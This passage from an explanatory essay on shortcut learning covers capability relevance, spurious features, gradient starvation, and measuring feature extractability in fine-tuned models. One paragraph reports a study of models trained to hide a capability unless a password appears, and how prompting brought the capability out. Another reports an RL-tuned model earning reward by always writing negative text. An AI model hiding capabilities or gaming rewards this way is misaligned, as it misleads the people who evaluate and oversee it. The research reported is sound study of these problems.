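With an 80% pattern, the grade for counting a's falls from 100% to 85%, but under the strict definition the ability is no longer relevant at all. The bottom row is needed for comparison because, on random strings, knowing the number of a's improves on a constant answer by less than one percentage point, so 40% overstates how useful the ability is.

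The grades also don't show that g changes between the two samples. The function that scores 40% on random strings outputs 1 when there are few a's and 0 when there are many. The function that fits the patterned sample, n + 1, scores only 22% on random strings. The grades leave out this last figure, which a developer needs in order to know how badly a shortcut will fail.

### How much g may do

It is unclear which g the original definition refers to. Suppose that f outputs both whether a passage is code and whether it is in Spanish. One g that fits the two-cell sample uses the code output and is right everywhere. Another g also fits the sample but uses the Spanish output, so it fails on Spanish prose. If strong relevance only requires that fine-tuning could produce a g that is right everywhere, f is strongly relevant. If it depends on the g that training produces, nobody can know before training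 whether f is strongly relevant. The phrase "can be transformed", which the definition applies to the capability, favours the first reading. On that reading, a model can have a strongly relevant capability and still learn a shortcut.

A more serious problem arises if g can be any function. Suppose a readout can recover the entire input from some layer, so that f passes the input through unchanged. An unrestricted g could then turn f into the solution of any task with definite answers, so f would be strongly relevant to all such tasks. *On the Power of Foundation Models* (2022) proves a related abstract theorem that a pretrained model can solve any task in a very broad class, given enough data, enough computing power and a fine-tuning component that learns the required function perfectly. Adjusting the prompt alone solves only the tasks that some prompt can represent. The paper also notes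 that the fine-tuning component is usually a small network in practice.

If g is unrestricted, the definition favours capabilities that do very little. Passing the text through unchanged counts as at least as relevant to every task as recognising its sentiment, because recognising sentiment discards information. But sentiment recognition is valuable because it leaves little for g to compute.

The definition places one limit on g. Fine-tuning must reach it with far less data than pretraining used, but the definition doesn't specify how much less. Ten billion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) is a thousandth of ten trillion, but still more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Jain and colleagues also restrict their study to fine-tuning with a learning rate often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. This restriction tends to keep g small but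 doesn't define how small it must be.

A stricter limit would put a price on g, such as the amount of information that the model has to absorb from the fine-tuning data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of this kind. They record the model's loss on each of the n training examples just before it trains on that example, and then subtract the loss that the finished model would have on n new ones:

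EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights before the i-th example, θ* for the final weights, ℓ for the loss on a single example and L_test for the average loss on test data. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Suppose a model starts by guessing yes-or-no labels, with a loss of one bit each, and later gets every label right with full confidence. The excess description length is 10 bits if it switches after 10 examples, and 10,000 bits if it switches after 10,000. One could then call a capability relevant only if the excess description length for g is below a stated number of bits.

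Donoway and colleagues show that different training algorithms can give different values of their measure for the same model and data, so the measured value would depend on more than the capability. Their measure also takes its test examples from the same distribution as the training data, so on a sample of patterned strings, the wrapper n + 1 would count as genuine learning.

Even with a limit on g, it may be hard to show that a model has no strongly relevant capability. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), which also treats a capability as a function over a domain, reports that transformers trained on structured artificial data learn to combine functions, producing what it calls an "explosion of capabilities". Ten functions that a model can apply in any order, with repeats, make 1,000 chains of three. Composition also makes it harder to separate f from g.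 If a model had learned both to count a's and to add one during pretraining, the wrapper n + 1 would itself be a pretrained capability.

### Dependence on the wider distribution

The choice of P_FT can change whether a capability is strongly or weakly relevant, even if the model and its training data stay the same. The ability to recognise Spanish is strongly relevant to a classifier that will only ever receive Spanish code and English prose, but only weakly relevant if the classifier could also receive Spanish prose. Similarly, the ability to judge sentiment in English may be strongly relevant to sorting English reviews but only weakly relevant once reviews in other languages are included. Relevance is therefore a relation between a capability, a sample and a wider distribution.

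The strict definition also doesn't account for how often a capability fails. A sentiment capability that fails on one ironic review in a million is weakly relevant, and so is one that fails on half of all reviews. Under the graded version, the first would score 99.9999% and the second 50%.

Donoway and colleagues weight learning by frequency in a similar way. In one of their toy models, the wider distribution is a mixture of separate parts, and the training data cover only one part, which has weight π. If the model learns a rule that lowers the loss on that part by Δ, its average loss over the whole distribution falls by πΔ. For example, a rule that saves one bit per example on a tenth of the inputs saves a tenth of a bit on average. This assumes that the rule doesn't affect the loss on the other parts. A shortcut may give confident wrong answers on those parts and raise the average loss.

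### Correct answers and causal features

Jain and colleagues describe a strongly relevant capability as one that "extracts a causally relevant feature" for the task, but their formal definition requires only correct outputs. Under that definition, if both review sites print the red border, the ability to detect it is strongly relevant even though the border is not causal.

A feature can also be causal even when the ability to detect it is not strongly relevant. For example, the choice between "was" and "wasn't" is causal in the interventional sense, but a strongly relevant capability must extract enough information to determine the answer, and detecting this choice does not.

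The formal definition thus matches the idea of a target feature more closely than the idea of causation. The counting task avoids this mismatch because its wider distribution includes strings in which the numbers of a's and b's vary separately. Adding an a to a string doesn't change the number of b's, so the non-causal feature is also the one that fails.

### Other accounts of having a capability

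Whether a pretrained capability is relevant also depends on what counts as having a capability. For example, a model's only information about a string might be the number of a's, and it might always answer with that number plus one. This model has the capability of counting a's under the definition of Jain and colleagues, because a linear readout can subtract one. The answer is different under other accounts.

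The simplest alternative looks only at behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a behaviour that a researcher can measure with some metric m. A model M has it if its average score over a distribution of queries q and prompts p reaches a threshold τ:

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

The score must also be clearly above the baseline and remain so when the wording changes slightly. By this standard, the example model can't count a's at all, because its answer is always one too high. Whether it can count b's depends on the queries, since it scores 100% on patterned strings and about 22% on random ones.

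A behavioural test needs no access to a model's weights, which is a considerable advantage when a company keeps them private. As *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out, though, there are many possible prompts for the same task, and slight differences between them can change the result. The scoring rule matters too. The paper that introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With n attempts on record, of which c are correct, the estimate is

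pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One problem in the paper asks for a function that counts even and odd palindromes, and three of the eight printed attempts are correct. That gives 38% for one attempt, 64% for two and 100% for six. With a threshold of 50%, the model lacks the capability if it has one attempt and has it if it has two.

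Low scores may also reflect poor prompting. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or steering (changing a model's internal activations while it runs), from absent ones, which require training. According to *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have repeatedly brought out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release. The paper tests methods for doing this on models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden capability without the password, but steering did not.

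A conditional account instead defines capability by what happens when the model tries to do the task. Philosophers often analyse human ability this way, so that someone who would swim if she tried is able to swim. A model can count as trying, whether or not it has intentions, when performing the task is the best explanation of its output. It has the capability if, under some choice of prompt and settings, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries in this sense.

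An experimenter can test whether a model is counting b's by editing its inputs. If it is, its answer should change when the number of b's changes and stay the same when only other letters change. For "abb", the example model answers 2, which is correct. Replacing the a with a c leaves two b's, but the answer falls to 1. Replacing one b with a c instead leaves only one b, but the answer stays at 2. The best explanation is that the model counts a's and adds one, so its correct answer on "abb" is no evidence that it can count b's, even though a plain accuracy score would count that answer as a success.

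This account still depends on a chosen distribution. Both edits break the pattern of one more b than a. If every string in use will follow that pattern, the edited strings are not a fair test of the model in that setting, and the model has an ability specific to that setting. The account is also hard to apply when no attempt is ever made. If fear always stops someone from trying to swim, it may be true that she would swim if she tried, but it is odd to say that she can. Likewise, if training has stopped a model from ever attempting a task, its outputs contain no attempts to assess, so a researcher would have to examine its internal computation.

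A model might also count as having a capability if a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it out. Donoway and colleagues contrast this kind of elicitation with teaching a new capability, and point out that a model can start with the same score in either case. They expect elicitation to need few examples because the right rule is already among a small number of candidates. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example may show which kind of answer the task requires. Teaching can require many more examples. If a task involves 100 separate concepts and each example illustrates one at random, seeing all of them takes about 519 examples on average. These contrasts come from toy models, which Donoway and colleagues offer as illustrations, not exact descriptions of how neural networks learn.

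Success after light fine-tuning is close to what strong relevance requires, but only if the evaluation covers the wider distribution. Suppose a tester takes the model that can only count a's, fine-tunes it briefly on patterned strings and evaluates it on other patterned strings. The model will score 100%, and she may wrongly conclude that it had a latent ability to count b's.

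## Why training favours the easier feature

A pretrained model may be able to detect both the target feature and a spurious one, and both may fit the fine-tuning sample. Gradient descent then largely determines which one the fine-tuned model relies on. Most of the early weight changes go to the feature that lowers the loss fastest. Once the loss is low, little error remains for the model to learn anything else from. This happens even in a model with only two weights.

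### A calculation with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The target feature t always equals y, and the spurious feature s always equals 5y. The model computes a score f = w_t·t + w_s·s and predicts the sign of f. Its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−yf)), the standard logistic (or cross-entropy) loss. The quantity yf, called the example's margin, is positive when the prediction is right.

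Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by the average over the examples of

Δw = η · σ(−yf) · y·(t, s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The factor σ(−yf) is close to 1 when the model is confidently wrong about an example, ½ when the score is zero, and close to 0 when the model is confidently right.

Training starts from zero weights, so the factor is ½ for every example. Since y·(t, s) is always (1, 5), the first step gives w_t = η/2 and w_s = 5η/2. The spurious feature has five times the weight and five times the scale, so it contributes 25 times as much to the score as the target does. Every later step points in the same direction, so the ratio stays at 25. After the first step, an input on which the features disagree has a margin of (η/2)(1 − 25) = −12η, so the model misclassifies it.

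Now suppose that 10% of the training examples are counterexamples, with s = −5y. The average of y·s falls from 5 to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, so the first step gives the causal feature a weight of η/2 and s a weight of 4η/2. In size, s now contributes 20 times as much to the score as the causal feature, and the model still gets every counterexample wrong, with a margin of (η/2)(1 − 20) = −9.5η.

The later steps are different. Let a = w_t be the target's contribution to the margin and b = 5w_s the spurious feature's. Ordinary examples have the margin a + b and counterexamples a − b, so each step changes the contributions by

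Δa = η[0.9σ(−a−b) + 0.1σ(b−a)]
Δb = 25η[0.9σ(−a−b) − 0.1σ(b−a)].

Both groups of examples increase a, but they pull b in opposite directions. With η = 0.1 and all the examples used at every step, training goes roughly as follows:

| Steps | Target's contribution, a | Spurious contribution, b | Margin on ordinary examples | Margin on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | −0.95 |
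| 12 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | −1.7 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

After about 12 steps, the ordinary examples have so little error left that the few counterexamples balance their effect on b, which starts to fall. The model gets the counterexamples right only after about 100 steps. From then on, b settles near ln 3 ≈ 1.1, while a keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps.

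In the long run, the weights approach the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This vector must satisfy w_t + 5w_s ≥ 1 for the ordinary examples and w_t − 5w_s ≥ 1 for the counterexamples. Adding the two conditions gives w_t ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0), which uses only the target feature. Without counterexamples, only the first condition applies, and the shortest solution is (1/26, 5/26), which depends mostly on the spurious feature.

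Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse this dataset with a general scale and share of counterexamples. They prove that the ratio of the spurious contribution to the target's falls only in proportion to 1/ln(time), and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In the table, the ratio is 0.28 after 1,000 steps and 0.17 after 10,000. If counterexamples make up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the model needs about 1,600 steps to get them right, and a developer who stopped after 500 would have a model with 99% training accuracy that follows the shortcut. Counterexamples work here, but they may work slowly, and fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the data at a low learning rate.

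### Simplicity bias

The spurious feature in the calculation was easier because of its scale, but a feature can also be easier because a simpler rule connects it to the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples have high values and negative examples have low ones, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

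Their theorem concerns data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and many dimensions of noise. Either feature alone determines the label. They train the first layer of a one-hidden-layer network using mini-batch gradient descent and the hinge loss. With high probability, the network puts nearly all its useful weight on the linear feature, while the weights on the banded feature barely move from their starting values.

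Shah and colleagues joined an image of a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, so that both halves predicted the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and replacing the photographs at random did not change their predictions. GoogLeNet, one of these networks, scored 95.4% when it had to classify the photographs alone, so it could have learned to use them. In another test, on artificial data, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while every complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy, although they reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed it.

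The results depend on how "feature" and "simple" are defined. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work used partly artificial datasets because it had no general definition of a feature. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) argues that the bias comes from particular design choices, especially the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies), and that it is useful on average but harmful on some real tasks. Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because both features in the two-feature calculation need only one cut.

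### Gradient starvation

The factor σ(−yf) explains why a feature learned early can slow the learning of another. An example with a margin of 2.2 has a factor of 0.1, so it contributes a fifth as much to the gradient as it did at the start, whichever feature produced the margin. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect in the case where one feature is more frequent than another.

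Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. The two-feature example shows this effect when training penalises large weights, here by 0.005 times the squared length of the weight vector. The target's final weight is about 3.4 when it is the only feature, but about 0.23 when the spurious feature is added without any counterexamples. The target is equally predictive in both cases, but the spurious feature lets the model fit the data with less weight on the target.

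The theorem assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss with a weight penalty, and a network that behaves as a linear function of its weights. It also assumes two features of unequal strength, linked by a small coupling. These features are directions computed from a matrix of the network's gradients, so they need not match anything a person would name, such as negation. The experiments cover less restricted cases. In one, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two crescents of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a nearly straight boundary could separate them, the network stopped using the vertical direction, even with longer training or other common regularisation methods. According to the paper, starvation can also help by keeping a model from fitting weak features that are only noise.

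Low loss is poor evidence that a model has learned everything useful in an example. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a transformer's loss on a passage drops as soon as the model recognises a phrase, even if it has not learned features that require reasoning.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Shortcuts would be less of a problem if long training always led to a solution like (1, 0). Nagarajan and colleagues ask why it doesn't on real data, even when the target feature predicts the label perfectly. They study only tasks that should be easy, in which the target features determine the label and have the same distribution in training and testing, the spurious feature takes only two values in training, and the two kinds of feature are independent given the label. They find two reasons why linear classifiers fail on these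 tasks.

The slow start in the table illustrates statistical skew. Ordinary examples outnumber counterexamples, so the early training steps build up the spurious weight, and later steps take a very long time to dilute it. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues used two versions of every training image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching versions until these outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change which boundaries separate the data, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

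A geometric skew affects even the maximum-margin solution. Suppose one of the ordinary examples is hard, with a target value of only 0.1y, and all the counterexamples have the usual value of y. A classifier that uses only the target needs a weight of 10 to give the hard example a margin of 1. With weights of 1.82 on the target and 0.164 on the spurious feature, every example still has a margin of at least 1, and the weight vector is less than a fifth as long. The maximum-margin solution therefore uses the spurious feature. It would misclassify a hard counterexample, but the training set does not contain one.

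Real datasets tend to have this shape because a larger group contains more hard examples. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate handwritten digits grow with the number of digits, and then took this growth as given in their theorem. If R is the length of the target-only weights that fit the counterexamples, divided by the length needed for the whole dataset, the spurious weight w_s satisfies

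1 − 2√R ≤ w_s ≤ 1/R − 1

when the spurious feature has a scale of 1. For R = 0.01 the weight is at least 0.8. For R = 0.9 it is at most 0.11.

### When a model memorises the counterexamples

A model with two inputs can get the counterexamples right only by using the target. Real data has many other details, such as the exact words of a passage, which a model can use to treat one training example as an exception.

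Suppose there are 1,000 examples, only one of which is a counterexample. The spurious feature has ten times the target's scale, and each input also contains 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. Using the target alone takes a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1. A weight of 0.15 on the spurious feature instead gives ordinary examples a margin of 1.5 and the counterexample −1.5. The model can raise the counterexample's margin to 1 by adding weights in the direction of that example's random numbers. This hardly changes any other margin, because in so many dimensions the random numbers of different examples have little in common. The added weights have a length of about 0.14, which makes the whole weight vector only about 0.21 long. The maximum-margin criterion selects the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so by that criterion using the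 spurious feature and memorising the counterexample is much better than using the target.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, prove a general version of this for linear models. With high probability, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the target if there are enough examples, fewer than 10% of them are counterexamples, there are enough random dimensions relative to the number of counterexamples, and the spurious feature's scale is large enough. In their experiment, 10% of the examples were counterexamples on average, and the model had 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. It reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but even after 50,000 passes its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the correlation was reversed.

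The result is notable because the target feature predicts the label perfectly. In many earlier examples it does not, so the spurious feature adds information and using it lowers expected loss on the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off between test loss and reliance on a spurious feature. Puli and colleagues show that shortcuts can arise even when they do not lower expected loss, because cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow and gradient descent reaches larger margins with the smallest weights. They also show that a linear classifier with the same margin on every example uses only the target feature if there are fewer input dimensions than examples.

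Larger models can memorise more. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to classify hair as blond or not in celebrity photographs, few of which showed blond men. They weighted the training loss so that every combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest made no training errors and did better on average, but their worst-group error was above 60%. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so the comparison does not show that small models avoid shortcuts by themselves.

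Sagawa and colleagues explain the preference by how many examples a model has to memorise. A model that follows the spurious feature has to memorise only the counterexamples, and they show that the squared length of its weights grows with their number. If the target feature is noisy, a model that uses it has to memorise every example on which it is unclear. Those examples are a constant fraction of the dataset, so the squared length grows with the total number of examples. The theorem requires a target feature much noisier than the spurious one and a majority of at least 2,000 in every 2,001 examples. In simulations with groups of equal size, larger models did better on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues also note that weighting the rare groups more heavily does not change the maximum-margin solution, which limits reweighting as a remedy for large models.

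### What pretraining changes

Most of these results are for training that starts from zero or random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already compute many features, and those features need little further learning. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the pretrained model.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work this out for diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own chain of weights and the output is the sum of the features times their coefficients. They assume squared error and training that fits the data exactly. Of all the solutions that fit, fine-tuning finds the one with the lowest total cost, where a coefficient z costs

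q_k(z) = (√k/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k)].

The number k is larger for features that had larger coefficients after pretraining, and a larger k makes z cheaper.

Applied to the two features from before, the formula shows how much this can matter. The target needs a coefficient of 1 to produce the label by itself, while the spurious feature needs only 0.2 because of its scale. With small starting weights of equal size in both layers (c = 0.01, in their notation) and output weights reset to zero, the costs are:

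| | Not used in pretraining | Used in pretraining with coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Target, coefficient 1** | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| **Spurious feature, coefficient 0.2** | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Pretraining on the target alone removes nearly all the advantage the spurious feature gets from its scale, but pretraining on both the target and the spurious feature restores it. Anguita and colleagues find that the effect of pretraining depends on the relative size of the starting weights in different layers, though they study accuracy in general rather than shortcuts. They observe similar effects of the starting weights in image networks and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

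*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by measuring complexity as description length. Pretraining stores some of the structure that a robust rule needs, so the rule takes fewer additional bits to describe and a model can learn it from a smaller dataset. The same argument applies to any spurious feature that pretraining has made available, such as the language of a passage, so how easily a feature can be extracted from a pretrained model should be measured in each case.

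A pretrained shortcut may also survive fine-tuning because nothing in the sample conflicts with it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray model that relied on text annotations in the corners of the images. Of the 123 images where the model relied on the annotations, it still did so on 121 after full fine-tuning. The annotations correlated with disease in the training data, so no gradient pushed the model away from using them.

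Training can also favour the spurious feature when the pretrained model is already good at the target task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the gradient is larger for whatever the pretrained model predicts less well. If a model can already write code, examples of code leave little error for the task itself, and most of the gradient may come from an unexpected pattern that all the examples share. This argument applies to patterns in the outputs, which are part of what the loss measures, so it does not contradict the finding that familiar input features are easy for a model to use.

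### Where the linear analysis stops

The two-feature calculation treats the features as given and only adjusts their weights. A large network comes close to this if its weights θ stay near their pretrained values θ₀, because then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

In a linear approximation of the model around θ₀, the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features, and training only adjusts their weights. This approximation can also help predict how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs.

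In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) bound the error of the linear approximation when fine-tuning uses squared loss and an explicit penalty on distance from θ₀. The bound is tighter when the pretrained model already fits the task well and its gradients change slowly near θ₀. They tested the theory on language models fine-tuned with LoRA. Too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model worse, but without the penalty, fine-tuning is not guaranteed to stay in the linear range, and they cite earlier work in which it sometimes did not.

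The approximation also fails when the model has to construct the target feature during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse such a case without linearising the network. The label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ (exclusive or, XOR), so neither input alone predicts it. A third input, the spurious feature, usually equals the label. They train both layers of a two-layer network with logistic loss, using a fresh batch of examples at each step.

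At first both features grow exponentially, but the spurious one has a head start that is larger by a factor of about the square root of the number of input dimensions. Once it produces large margins on the ordinary examples, it suppresses the growth of the XOR feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of counterexamples shrinks fast enough as the number of dimensions grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary inputs and 0% on counterexamples. The same amount of data would be enough to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

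When the share of counterexamples stays constant, the evidence is more encouraging but preliminary. In simulations with 100 dimensions, some units began to learn XOR after around 500 steps, while others kept computing the spurious feature. In a simplified version with one unit and a share λ of counterexamples, the spurious margin levels off at ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.1 this is about 2.2, close to the peak of 2.0 in the two-feature table. The XOR feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) times the spurious margin. Reducing λ from 10% to 1% cuts this rate by a factor of about four.

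Theory for transformers covers narrower settings. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that the more strongly correlated of two features in the fine-tuning data converges earlier. Attention to the correct feature can also grow more slowly than interference from incorrect ones, so that fine-tuning makes the model worse even on features from its original training. No comparable theorem covers a full-size language model fine-tuned on ordinary text. The linear analysis is a reasonable first approximation if such a model already represents the target feature. If the model has to build that feature from simpler ones, the shortcut has an early advantage that the linear analysis doesn't account for.

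## Predicting which feature a fine-tuned model will use

To apply this theory to a particular model, a developer would have to measure how easy each feature is for that model before fine-tuning it. Researchers have tried measuring how much data a classifier needs to learn each feature by itself, and comparing features in pairs to rate each one from the results, much as chess federations rate players. Both methods usually predict which feature the model will use when one is much easier than the other. They are less reliable when the features are about equally easy, and on inputs that have the target feature without the spurious one.

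### Description length as a measure of extractability

To check whether a model represents a feature, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier on the model's internal activations, such as the one Jain and colleagues use. The probe's accuracy shows whether it can decode the feature, but not how hard the feature is to decode. With enough data, probes might reach 99% accuracy both at detecting the word "dog" and at detecting whether "dog" is the subject of "run", even though the second feature is harder to decode.

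Lovering and colleagues therefore measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), which also reflects how much data the classifier needs. Suppose someone has to send a list of yes-or-no labels to a receiver who already has the sentences. Without any help, each label costs one bit. Once the first block has arrived, however, sender and receiver can train the same classifier on it and use the predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total cost is

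MDL = n₁ − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁, θᵢ)

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the sentences and labels of block i + 1, and θᵢ is the classifier after training on the first i blocks. If a classifier learns to detect "dog" after 100 labels and from then on gives every right answer a probability of 99%, sending 1,000 labels costs about 113 bits. If it needs 500 labels to learn to detect "dog" as a subject, the cost is about 507 bits. The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues starts from a similar sum.

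The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) measures how extractable the target feature is relative to the spurious one, and it is above 1 when the target is easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues combined this ratio with the counterexample rate, the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target, as a measure of the evidence against the spurious feature. They predicted that when the ratio is higher, a model would need a lower counterexample rate to use the target feature.

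They trained all the model's weights instead of a small probe on a frozen model, so their description length measures how quickly fine-tuning picks up a feature when no other feature competes with it. This makes the prediction more plausible, but less surprising, than a prediction from frozen activations would be.

### Four artificial features and twenty grammars

The first test used a small recurrent network, trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. Lovering and colleagues started from 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, and replaced between 0% and 50% of them with counterexamples. They tried four target features:

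| Target feature | MDL of target (thousand bits) | MDL of spurious feature (thousand bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.259 |
| Sequence begins with a duplicate | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Two adjacent numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last number | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

The network's error fell to zero at a counterexample rate of 0.1% when the target was "contains a 1", but it kept making errors even at high counterexample rates when the target was "first number equals last".

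The result fits the prediction, but the targets tested were either very easy (one) or very hard (three), and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a wider range of features would make the result more solid. The largest description lengths also need careful interpretation. Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier takes only 200,000 bits, but two of the targets took more than that with one, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and then made confident mistakes.

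For the second test, they generated English sentences from templates and fine-tuned pretrained models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The templates covered three grammar rules, each paired with several spurious features, for 20 datasets in total. For example, English allows "ever" only in certain contexts, such as after "no". In one dataset, every grammatical training sentence contained a negation word, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned." The counterexamples were sentences like "The student who was not wrong ever resigned," where the negation is in the wrong place. Each training set had 2,000 sentences, so a counterexample rate of 0.1% meant two sentences.

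Lovering and colleagues scored each model on each dataset by its F-score, which is 1 for perfect classification, averaged over all counterexample rates. A high average means that the model used the target with little evidence. They then computed the rank correlation between this average and the description lengths:

| Model | Correlation with MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Correlation with MDL(t) alone | Correlation with MDL(s) alone |
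|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| **RoBERTa** | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| **GPT-2** | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| **T5** | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| **Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors** | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

On datasets where the target feature was easier than the spurious feature, the pretrained models often learned the target without any counterexamples. This is the most useful result for a developer whose data contain no counterexamples.

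The ratio isn't always the best predictor. For T5, the description length of the target feature alone predicts better, and for RoBERTa, the description length of the spurious feature contains nearly all the predictive information. With 20 datasets, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.57 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.8, so the differences between the pretrained models may be noise. The result for the recurrent network also depends on the outcome measure. Lovering and colleagues first used the lowest counterexample rate at which the F-score exceeded 0.99, which should fall as the ratio rises. By that measure, the correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.58 for the recurrent network, which solved only 11 of the 20 tasks.

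A more basic limitation is that the grammar tests contain no sentences with the target feature but not the spurious one, because these were often difficult to write. A model that had learned to require both features would therefore get a perfect F-score even though it would reject some grammatical sentences. In the artificial task, where target-only sequences were easy to make, the network with the easy target feature classified them correctly.

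Lovering and colleagues also note that they had not shown that extractability causes feature use. A direct test would be to make a feature easier to extract, for instance by first training the model on a related task, and then check whether the fine-tuned model relies on it more.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

Developers of chatbots often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The examples have no correct labels, so it wasn't obvious that the same rule would hold. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on GPT-2 using proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

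The model had to continue film reviews from their openings. A sentiment classifier rewarded positive text if the target feature was present and negative text otherwise. Most of the features were short prefixes. In one task, the target feature was "film" and the spurious feature was "A". The prefix was "A film review:" when both were present, "Movie review:" when neither was, and "A movie review:" in the counterexamples, which had only the spurious feature.

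| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Counterexample rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | Word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The last column gives the rate of counterexamples at which the model began to earn a high reward on held-out prompts with only the spurious feature. The tasks fall in the order that extractability predicts. The clearest evidence is the row with the dash, where swapping the roles of the same two features reduced the counterexamples needed from half the data to none. The two middle rows are less informative because their ratios each have an uncertainty of 0.05. The film task may therefore not be easier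 than the rating task, although the rating task needed five times as many counterexamples.

The rate of 0.5 for counting spaces probably overstates what the model learned. At that rate, half the training prompts are counterexamples and another quarter have neither feature, so negative text is correct for 75% of them. A model that always writes negative text would do well on the counterexamples without counting any spaces. Cruz and colleagues saw the reward on prompts with both features drop sharply in this task, and they suggest that the model had learned to always write negative text.

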